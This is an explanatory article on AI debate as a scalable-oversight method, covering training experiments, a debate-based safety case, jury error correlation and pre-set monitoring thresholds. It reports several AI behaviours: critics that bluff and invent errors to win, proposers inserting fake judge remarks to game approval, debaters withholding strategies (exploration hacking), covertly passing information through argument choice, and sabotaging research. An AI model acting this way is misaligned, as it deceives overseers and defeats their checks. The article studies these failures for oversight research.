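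With the Llama judge, both debate formats improved the proposer's accuracy on new problems more than training without a critic did, but less than training with true answers did. With the Qwen judge, the four methods differed little because that judge could classify almost every solution correctly at the start.

In the longer format, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge's accuracy fell in the same way, but more slowly and not as far. The critic had learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emphatic language whether or not it had found a real error, and in the longer format it often waited until the last turn to do so.

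Training produced this side-dependent verdict. The critic earned a reward only when the judge rejected a solution, so it had no reason to admit when a solution was correct. It also spoke last, so the proposer could not answer its final attack.

The positive result for the proposer is preliminary. The published comparison shows only one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for training without a critic. They also didn't test a critic that stayed fixed while the proposer trained, so the experiment can't show whether training the critic helped.

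### Why the proposer improved anyway

The proposer's answers improved even though the judge was rejecting so many correct ones, probably because of how the training calculated its signal. It ran eight debates on each problem and compared each solution's reward with the average for that problem. If the critic makes the judge equally harsh towards all eight solutions, the harshness cancels out, and training can still favor correct solutions as long as the judge accepts them more often than incorrect ones.

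Suppose that 70% of solutions are correct and the judge becomes much harsher during training:

| | Accepts correct solutions | Accepts incorrect solutions | Judge accuracy | Proposer's gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 75% | 70.5% | 15 points |
| After | 20% | 5% | 42.5% | 15 points |

Judge accuracy falls by 28 points, but being right helps the proposer as much as before. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how strongly verdicts correlate with the truth, also stays at about 0.2.

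The proposer can learn only while the critic sometimes loses. If the judge accepted 1% of solutions, about 92% of groups of eight would contain no accepted solution, and the proposer could learn nothing from them. Improving answers therefore do not show that a debate is healthy, because the critic may be getting closer to winning every time, which would leave the proposer with no training signal.

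### Debate training with a restricted critic

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Their debaters started from a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

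They compared debate with training the proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training it on the true answers. The last method serves as a rough ceiling. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers. The share of the gap that debate closed is the gain from adding a critic divided by the gain from using true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

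The 45% is a rough estimate, because it divides one small difference by another. The ceiling comes from a single training run. If its true peak were 75.9%, the bottom of its 95% interval, debate would have closed about 66% of the gap. If debate's peak were 73.7%, the bottom of its interval, the share would be about 23%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the intervals treat several solutions to the same problem as independent, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

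Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising after the peak while the proposer's accuracy fell. The proposer learned to add remarks to its solutions that were made to look like comments from the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions had such remarks when training was 30% complete, and nearly all had them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

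With a critic, these remarks did not appear late in training, although the proposer still took mathematical shortcuts. The Matthews coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak. This is valuable because developers use a judge when they don't have an answer key to train on for every task, so they usually can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

However, debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions and partly because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

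Training the critic seemed essential. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs with no critic. But Arcadia Alignment got most of the benefit from an ordinary critic when it used best-of-N sampling in place of training. One possible reason is that a fixed critic can handle slightly better solutions but not a proposer that has thousands of attempts to get around it.

### What the word limit does and what it costs

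The training worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

The judge tended to favor long critiques, so the critic could win by writing more. In their blog post on the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say the critic also benefited from going second, because it could read the solution before attacking it, while the proposer had to write something that would survive whatever attack came next. They see this partly as a good thing, since it forces the proposer to be overwhelmingly convincing.

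The remedy was to limit critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalize longer ones. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate the debate.

A word limit weakens good criticisms as well as bluffs. A subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, and a judge may not follow a compressed explanation. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't consider the limit a satisfactory long-term solution. They expect debate training with current models to lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. Finding suitable restrictions also took some trial and error, which is easier in mathematics because the researchers can check the answers.

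Telling the critic to be honest didn't solve the problem. After training, critics instructed to confirm correct solutions and mention only errors that mattered behaved the same way as critics instructed to give the strongest evidence against every solution. Both often conceded at first but rarely did so by the end. Some of their objections were to steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, which seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

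Rewards also outweighed instructions for the proposer, with a better outcome. When Kenton and colleagues told it to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. This is encouraging for the honesty premise, but a model instructed to be wrong is a milder test than one that has learned to deceive.

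### How a weaker judge changes the debate

Kenton and colleagues also trained with a weakened judge, which could not reason before giving its verdict and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. This judge was unlikely to solve the problems alone and was easily swayed by the critic. The critic relied mostly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Almost all of its valid criticisms were about transcription mistakes.

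Letting the proposer reply made the verdicts more reliable, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a single critique. The replies were flawed too, often using emphatic formatting and accusations, but bluffs were less useful when the opponent could answer them.

When Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the verdicts got worse. Yet the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. As in the Qwen experiment, the proposer could learn from a judge that the critic often fooled.

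### Knowing the truth without being able to convey it

Critics might bluff because they can't find real errors. To test this, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained the critic using the true answers. In one version, they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict, which meant supporting correct solutions and attacking incorrect ones, and it improved only slowly.

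The critic could therefore learn to recognise the truth much more easily than to persuade the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that its first impression influenced them too much. Either would be a problem for debate, which relies on the truthful side having an advantage.

These results don't establish that lies were easier to defend, because no critic in this test was rewarded for making the judge wrong, and the rewards aren't directly comparable with those in the main experiment. But the slow progress is a worrying contrast to the unrestricted critic, which soon won almost every debate without any such help.

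### Why the two mathematics experiments differ in emphasis

The Qwen experiment is mainly a warning about judge hacking, while Kenton and colleagues present debate as a way to reduce it. Several differences in experimental design could explain the contrast.

| | Qwen experiment | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder levels of MATH, which the model could largely solve at the start | Contest problems with more room for improvement |
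| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model as the debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, averaging eight votes |
| Limits on the debaters | At most 768 tokens per piece of text, including private reasoning | At most 50 to 150 words for the critique, with longer private reasoning |
| Critic's last word | Yes | Yes, except in runs with a reply |
| Measures of success | Proposer accuracy and judge accuracy | Proposer accuracy and the Matthews coefficient |

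Kenton and colleagues stress that the difficulty of the problems matters. They think the Qwen team weakened the model by cutting its reasoning short because the problems were easy. Easy problems could also encourage a critic to bluff. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that wins only when it finds a real error wins 10% of its debates, and it can win more only by getting correct solutions rejected. If 70% are correct, honest criticism can win 30%. Harder problems therefore increase the reward for finding real errors, though they don't remove the reward for bluffing.

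The word limit is probably at least as important. Without it, the critic in the Gemini experiment also learned to defeat almost every solution, as the unrestricted critic in the Qwen experiment did. Kenton and colleagues treated this as a fault in the game to fix before the main comparison, while the Qwen team reported it as a central finding.

Judge accuracy drops whenever a critic gets many more correct solutions rejected, but the Matthews coefficient drops only if the judge also becomes worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, as the example with the harsher judge shows. The fall in accuracy in the Qwen experiment therefore doesn't measure how much useful information the verdicts lost. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in the coefficient, so some of the fall in accuracy might not count as reward hacking.

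It is hard to explain why the proposer's accuracy collapsed against an unrestricted critic in the Gemini experiment but kept improving in the Qwen experiment. Perhaps the Qwen critic still lost often enough to leave a useful training signal. The Qwen runs were also short, at around 100 training steps, so the proposer might have got worse in longer runs. Running the Qwen experiment for longer, with and without a word limit, would help settle this.

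## What would count as failure of a debate scheme in use

Nearly all the experiments described so far used questions with known answers, so the researchers could count the judge's mistakes. In real use nobody has the answers, so a developer has to decide from other evidence whether to keep trusting the verdicts. That decision depends on what the developer needs the verdicts for.

### A safety case built on debate

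A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what such an argument would need for a model trained by debate. Their example is a research agent inside an AI company. It works in a sealed-off data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, does work that would take a human one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The danger they examine most closely is sabotage, such as faked data or false claims in the paper.

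Their argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play the game well, so that neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. When both debaters play that well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because the debates and the training continue.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause unacceptable harm.

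The second claim is the hardest to support because nobody can check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process, M, which would follow every argument and counterargument to its end and put each one to a simulated human judge. The claim holds if debate gives nearly the same answers as M and M's answers are mostly true.

| Warning sign | Part of the argument it breaks |
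|---|---|
| False arguments that an honest debater can't refute | Claim 2, because M would reach the flaw and debate doesn't |
| Verdicts that follow the assigned side, position or style | Claim 2, because M relies on the same faulty judgement. Also claim 1 if one role wins almost every time, since training then has nothing to learn from |
| Judge accuracy that doesn't rise with debater strength | The step from claim 1 to claim 2, because better play doesn't bring more correct answers |

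Buhl and colleagues name obfuscated arguments and systematic judge error as threats to claim 2. The rest of the table is inference. The last row needs a qualification because claim 2 is about the error rate, not a trend. A flat slope does no harm if judges are already right 98% of the time.

Some failures would produce none of these signs. A debater might avoid a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it, for example by withholding counterarguments to keep them hidden from people. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. The verdicts could look stable while it happened. Claim 1 therefore needs evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get it. They don't think current techniques are enough to turn their sketch into a strong safety case.

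In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, good oversight is only the first step in training a safe model. Developers must then use it to improve the model, and work out which tasks to oversee so that the model also behaves well on the rest. In case this fails, they also monitor the model and restrict its access, as they would for an untrusted insider. On this view, accurate verdicts aren't enough to make a model safe, and there is other protection if a debate scheme fails.

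### Random and systematic mistakes

Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random mistakes to cancel out over training because they push the model in no particular direction, whereas systematic mistakes keep pushing it the same way. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists some sources of systematic mistakes, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

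The difference matters most for claim 4. Suppose the research agent takes 1,000 actions in each work cycle, the judge misses a bad action 1% of the time, and the agent needs 30 undetected bad actions to sabotage a paper. If the judge's errors are independent, it misses about 10 bad actions per cycle, and the chance of it missing 30 is below one in a million. Now suppose the judge catches every bad action except on one topic, where it misses them all, and that topic takes up one cycle in a hundred. The average error rate is still 1%, but in that cycle the agent can take 1,000 bad actions undetected. Buhl and colleagues propose a calculation of this general kind. The figures here are invented, but they show how much the result depends on whether errors cluster.

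Repeating a debate catches fewer false papers when the judge tends to make the same mistake each time. Buhl and colleagues would accept a finished paper only if it survives several debates in a row. If a false paper has a 30% chance of surviving each of five independent debates, it passes all five about 0.2% of the time. But if the same trick works on the judge every time, the paper can pass all five up to 30% of the time.

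### What a jury can fix

Adding judges is the obvious remedy. If seven judges are each right 65% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(7, k) × 0.65ᵏ × 0.35⁷⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 4 to 7, ≈ 0.80

If all seven judges err on the same questions, the majority is right 65% of the time, the same as a single judge, so the other six add cost without adding accuracy.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata make a related argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues summarise it, judges' systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury may reduce that risk, but voting preserves any bias the judges share. The paper leaves open how to weigh the jurors' confidence, how diverse they should be, whether they should discuss the case, and whether to mix people with models. Carro and colleagues found that enlarging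 their own panels of identical models didn't help, which fits the prediction about shared bias.

The available measurements suggest that a jury made of a single model is barely more accurate than one judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how strongly errors correlate within such juries, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). On LLMBar, a test in which judges compare two answers, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 juries and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax juries. Under the same statistical model, if seven judges are each right 65% of the time, their majority is right 80% of the time when their errors are independent, 69% at a correlation of 0.3, and about 65.5% at 0.7.

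Juries that mixed model families in the same experiments also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Choosing models with different weaknesses might do better, but that requires knowing which questions each model gets wrong, which nobody knows in real use.

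*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised decision model was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, was wrong in the same way in 82 of them. Some of these cases may have faulty answer keys, which would exaggerate how often the judges share errors. Even so, agreement between model judges is weak evidence that they are right.

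Average accuracy can also hide a weakness that all the judges share. Suppose one trick fools every judge on the same 20% of questions, and the judges are independently right 81.25% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 65% of the time overall, and a jury of seven is right 78% of the time, almost as often as if its judges were fully independent. But adding judges can't raise accuracy above 80%, whereas 51 fully independent judges, each right 65% of the time, would reach about 99%. A debater rewarded for winning has an incentive to steer towards questions where the trick works. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial for this reason to test the worst claims a debater could steer towards and not just typical ones.

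Unanimity among judges may be a bad sign. The standard theory of juries assumes that each juror receives independent evidence, so more votes for guilt always mean stronger evidence of guilt. *When consensus acquits*, a paper on ancient Jewish courts, points out that the theory does not cover panels that someone can capture. In debate, a sudden rise in agreement among judges during training might mean that the arguments have improved, or that a debater has found a weakness that all the judges share.

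### What a developer can measure without an answer key

Swap tests need no answer key, and they give a firm limit on accuracy. When a judge gives opposite verdicts on the same question, one of them is wrong. If this happens on a share f of two-answer questions when the order changes, then

average accuracy over both orders ≤ 1 − f/2

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the small Qwen3-1.7B model reversed 32% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the two answers changed places, so its accuracy can't have been above 84%. The MiniMax models reversed 12% to 15%, which caps their accuracy at 93% or 94%.

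There is no matching lower limit on accuracy, because a judge that never reverses a verdict could be right or wrong about everything. A judge that always believes the more technical-sounding answer will be consistent across speaking orders and debaters, but wrong whenever the correct answer sounds less technical. Swap tests can only detect dependence on the features that someone thought to swap.

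Win rates by role are just as easy to record, but harder to interpret. Rising approval of a proposer can mean better answers or judge hacking. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, its approval rose first because its answers improved and later because it was hacking the judge. Extreme win rates are more useful as a sign of failure, because they leave almost no training signal, whatever the cause.

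A judge's confidence is useful only after someone has checked it against known answers. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the most confident human judges were more accurate than the rest, but they gave just 28% of the verdicts. They were still overconfident, which showed only when their verdicts were compared with an answer key. The problem can be worse in training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, finds that a model judging answers without a reference solution doesn't reliably track their correctness, so training it on its own verdicts can make its answers more convincing without making them more correct.

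Other label-free tests change the judge or how the debaters are trained. A developer can show the debates to a second judge that the debaters never trained against, as Arnesen and colleagues did, and look for arguments that persuade only the first. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the proposer and continuing to train the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back better strategies. A fall would be ambiguous, because the critic might have found real errors or a new way to fool the judge.

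Before anyone uses debate to label answers on a new kind of question, Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verifies criticisms or takes the critic's word. A developer can do the second check by reading the transcripts, but the first requires questions with known answers.

Obfuscated arguments are harder to monitor because, by definition, neither debater can point to the flaw. Some protocols let a critic reject an argument as too delicate, and the developer can count how often that happens as a partial substitute. But debaters may not be able to tell whether an argument is delicate. Prover-estimator debate can make an argument sturdier by taking a majority over several pieces of evidence, provided they are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*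 stresses that no one can verify their independence by asking the human judge more questions. Sixty favourable drug studies look sturdy, but if they all used the same faulty data, a single error would overturn them all.

Verdicts also can't show what else a debate has communicated. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a debater that wins with acceptable arguments but uses its choice among them to pass on information about something unrelated. In the paper's model, small distortions in each statement leave the outcome unchanged, while the information passed on can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes looking for small discrepancies that persist over many rounds, which would reduce the information passed on but not eliminate it.

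### Planting questions with known answers

To estimate accuracy, a developer can mix questions with known answers into the real ones. The developer can then compute the earlier measures on these seeded questions, including the Matthews coefficient and the agent score difference that Sudhir and colleagues use to measure the reward for honesty. Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates in checkable subjects such as mathematics for much the same purpose.

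Seeded questions are probably easier than the real ones, because somebody has already answered them without needing a debate. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of the seeded questions, but 30% of the real questions are of a harder kind on which it can only guess. Its accuracy on the real questions is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. Buhl and colleagues warn that results in checkable subjects may not carry over to others, and that looking for known biases won't reveal unknown ones. A debater might also recognise a seeded question and behave better on it.

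Developers could make the seeds more realistic in several ways, though these are suggestions and not established practice. They could use a deliberately weak judge on checkable questions, as Kenton and colleagues did, to imitate the gap in ability expected later. Experts could also plant a subtle error in a long piece of work they had already verified. The best seeds are real questions that eventually get an answer, for instance when someone runs the experiment the debaters were arguing about, but those answers arrive late.

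### Whether to stop, tolerate or repair

Some readers would stop relying on a judge as soon as its verdicts depend on the side. Systematic errors don't average out, and a debater trained to win will look for them. No one knows how much systematic error is acceptable, since Buhl and colleagues leave open what level is "low enough". Without an answer key, a developer can't easily tell a harmless bias from one that a debater is learning to exploit.

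However, training can tolerate a good deal of bias, since answers improved in the experiments where the judge was misled. The direction of the bias also matters. A judge who leans towards the critic mostly rejects right answers, which makes the scheme less useful, while one who leans towards the proposer accepts wrong answers, which is a safety problem.

Changing the rules may also fix a failure. Word limits stopped the critic from dominating Kenton and colleagues' debates, and under Li and colleagues' protocol the critic doesn't have to find a hidden flaw. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses how to strengthen the debate protocol against human error. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong, although someone must first identify those questions.

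The case for tolerance is strong for training but incomplete for real use. Researchers know that answers improved under a misled judge only because they had an answer key. A developer who calls a bias harmless needs similar evidence, which is most likely to come from seeded questions. The case for repair has a related weakness, because a new rule may remove the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, averaging over both speaking orders hides a judge's preference for the first speaker but leaves the judge no better informed.

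The test for failure seems to depend on whether debate is used to reach a single verdict or to train a model. Someone relying on a single verdict can swap the order on that question, and should disregard the verdict if it changes. In training, the test should be whether the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, whatever the overall win rates.

### Deciding in advance

A warning sign is of little use if the developer decides what it means only after seeing it. An innocent explanation, such as harder questions or an unlucky sample, will usually be available, and a developer who has paid for a long training run will want to believe it. So the developer should choose the measure, the threshold, the number of debates and the response in advance. The thresholds in this table are illustrations, not figures from the literature.

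| Measure | Alarm | Debates | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts reversed when the order changes | 20%, against 10% when the same debate is rerun unchanged | About 200 of each | Stop acting on single verdicts, and change the judge or the format |
| Win rate of each role | One role wins more than 95% | All recent training debates | Pause training and restrict the winning role |
| Acceptance of right and wrong seeded answers | No significant difference | About 140 right and 140 wrong answers | Return to the last saved model that passed |
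| Wrong seeded answers accepted, where one error could be serious | Any | About 300 wrong answers | Don't rely on the verdicts for such decisions |

The first and third sample sizes come from the formula given earlier. With 140 right answers and 140 wrong ones, a judge that accepts 80% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones would pass about four times in five. The last row needs 300 answers so that, if the judge accepts none of them, we can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of such answers.

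OpenAI's target of 90% accuracy in the physics debates is a rare example of a threshold set in advance. The number of debates also matters, because a judge who gets 90 out of 100 right might easily have a true accuracy of 85%. To rule out a true accuracy of 90% or less at the 5% significance level, the judge would need at least 96 out of 100 right.

A developer who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and people start ignoring the alarms after a few of them. Requiring a second alarm on a fresh set of debates lowers the chance to about 12% but adds a short delay.

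Developers can test for some of these failures with little compute. Arcadia Alignment found that choosing the best of ten arguments could expose judge hacking in some cases, before any training. If a scheme fails its own thresholds under this selection alone, there is little reason to expect it to pass after thousands of training steps.

The seeded questions must not be used in training or in designing the rules. If a developer keeps adjusting word limits or judge instructions until the scheme does well on the seeded questions, the scheme has in effect been fitted to them, and the developer can only test whether the changes worked by using a new set.
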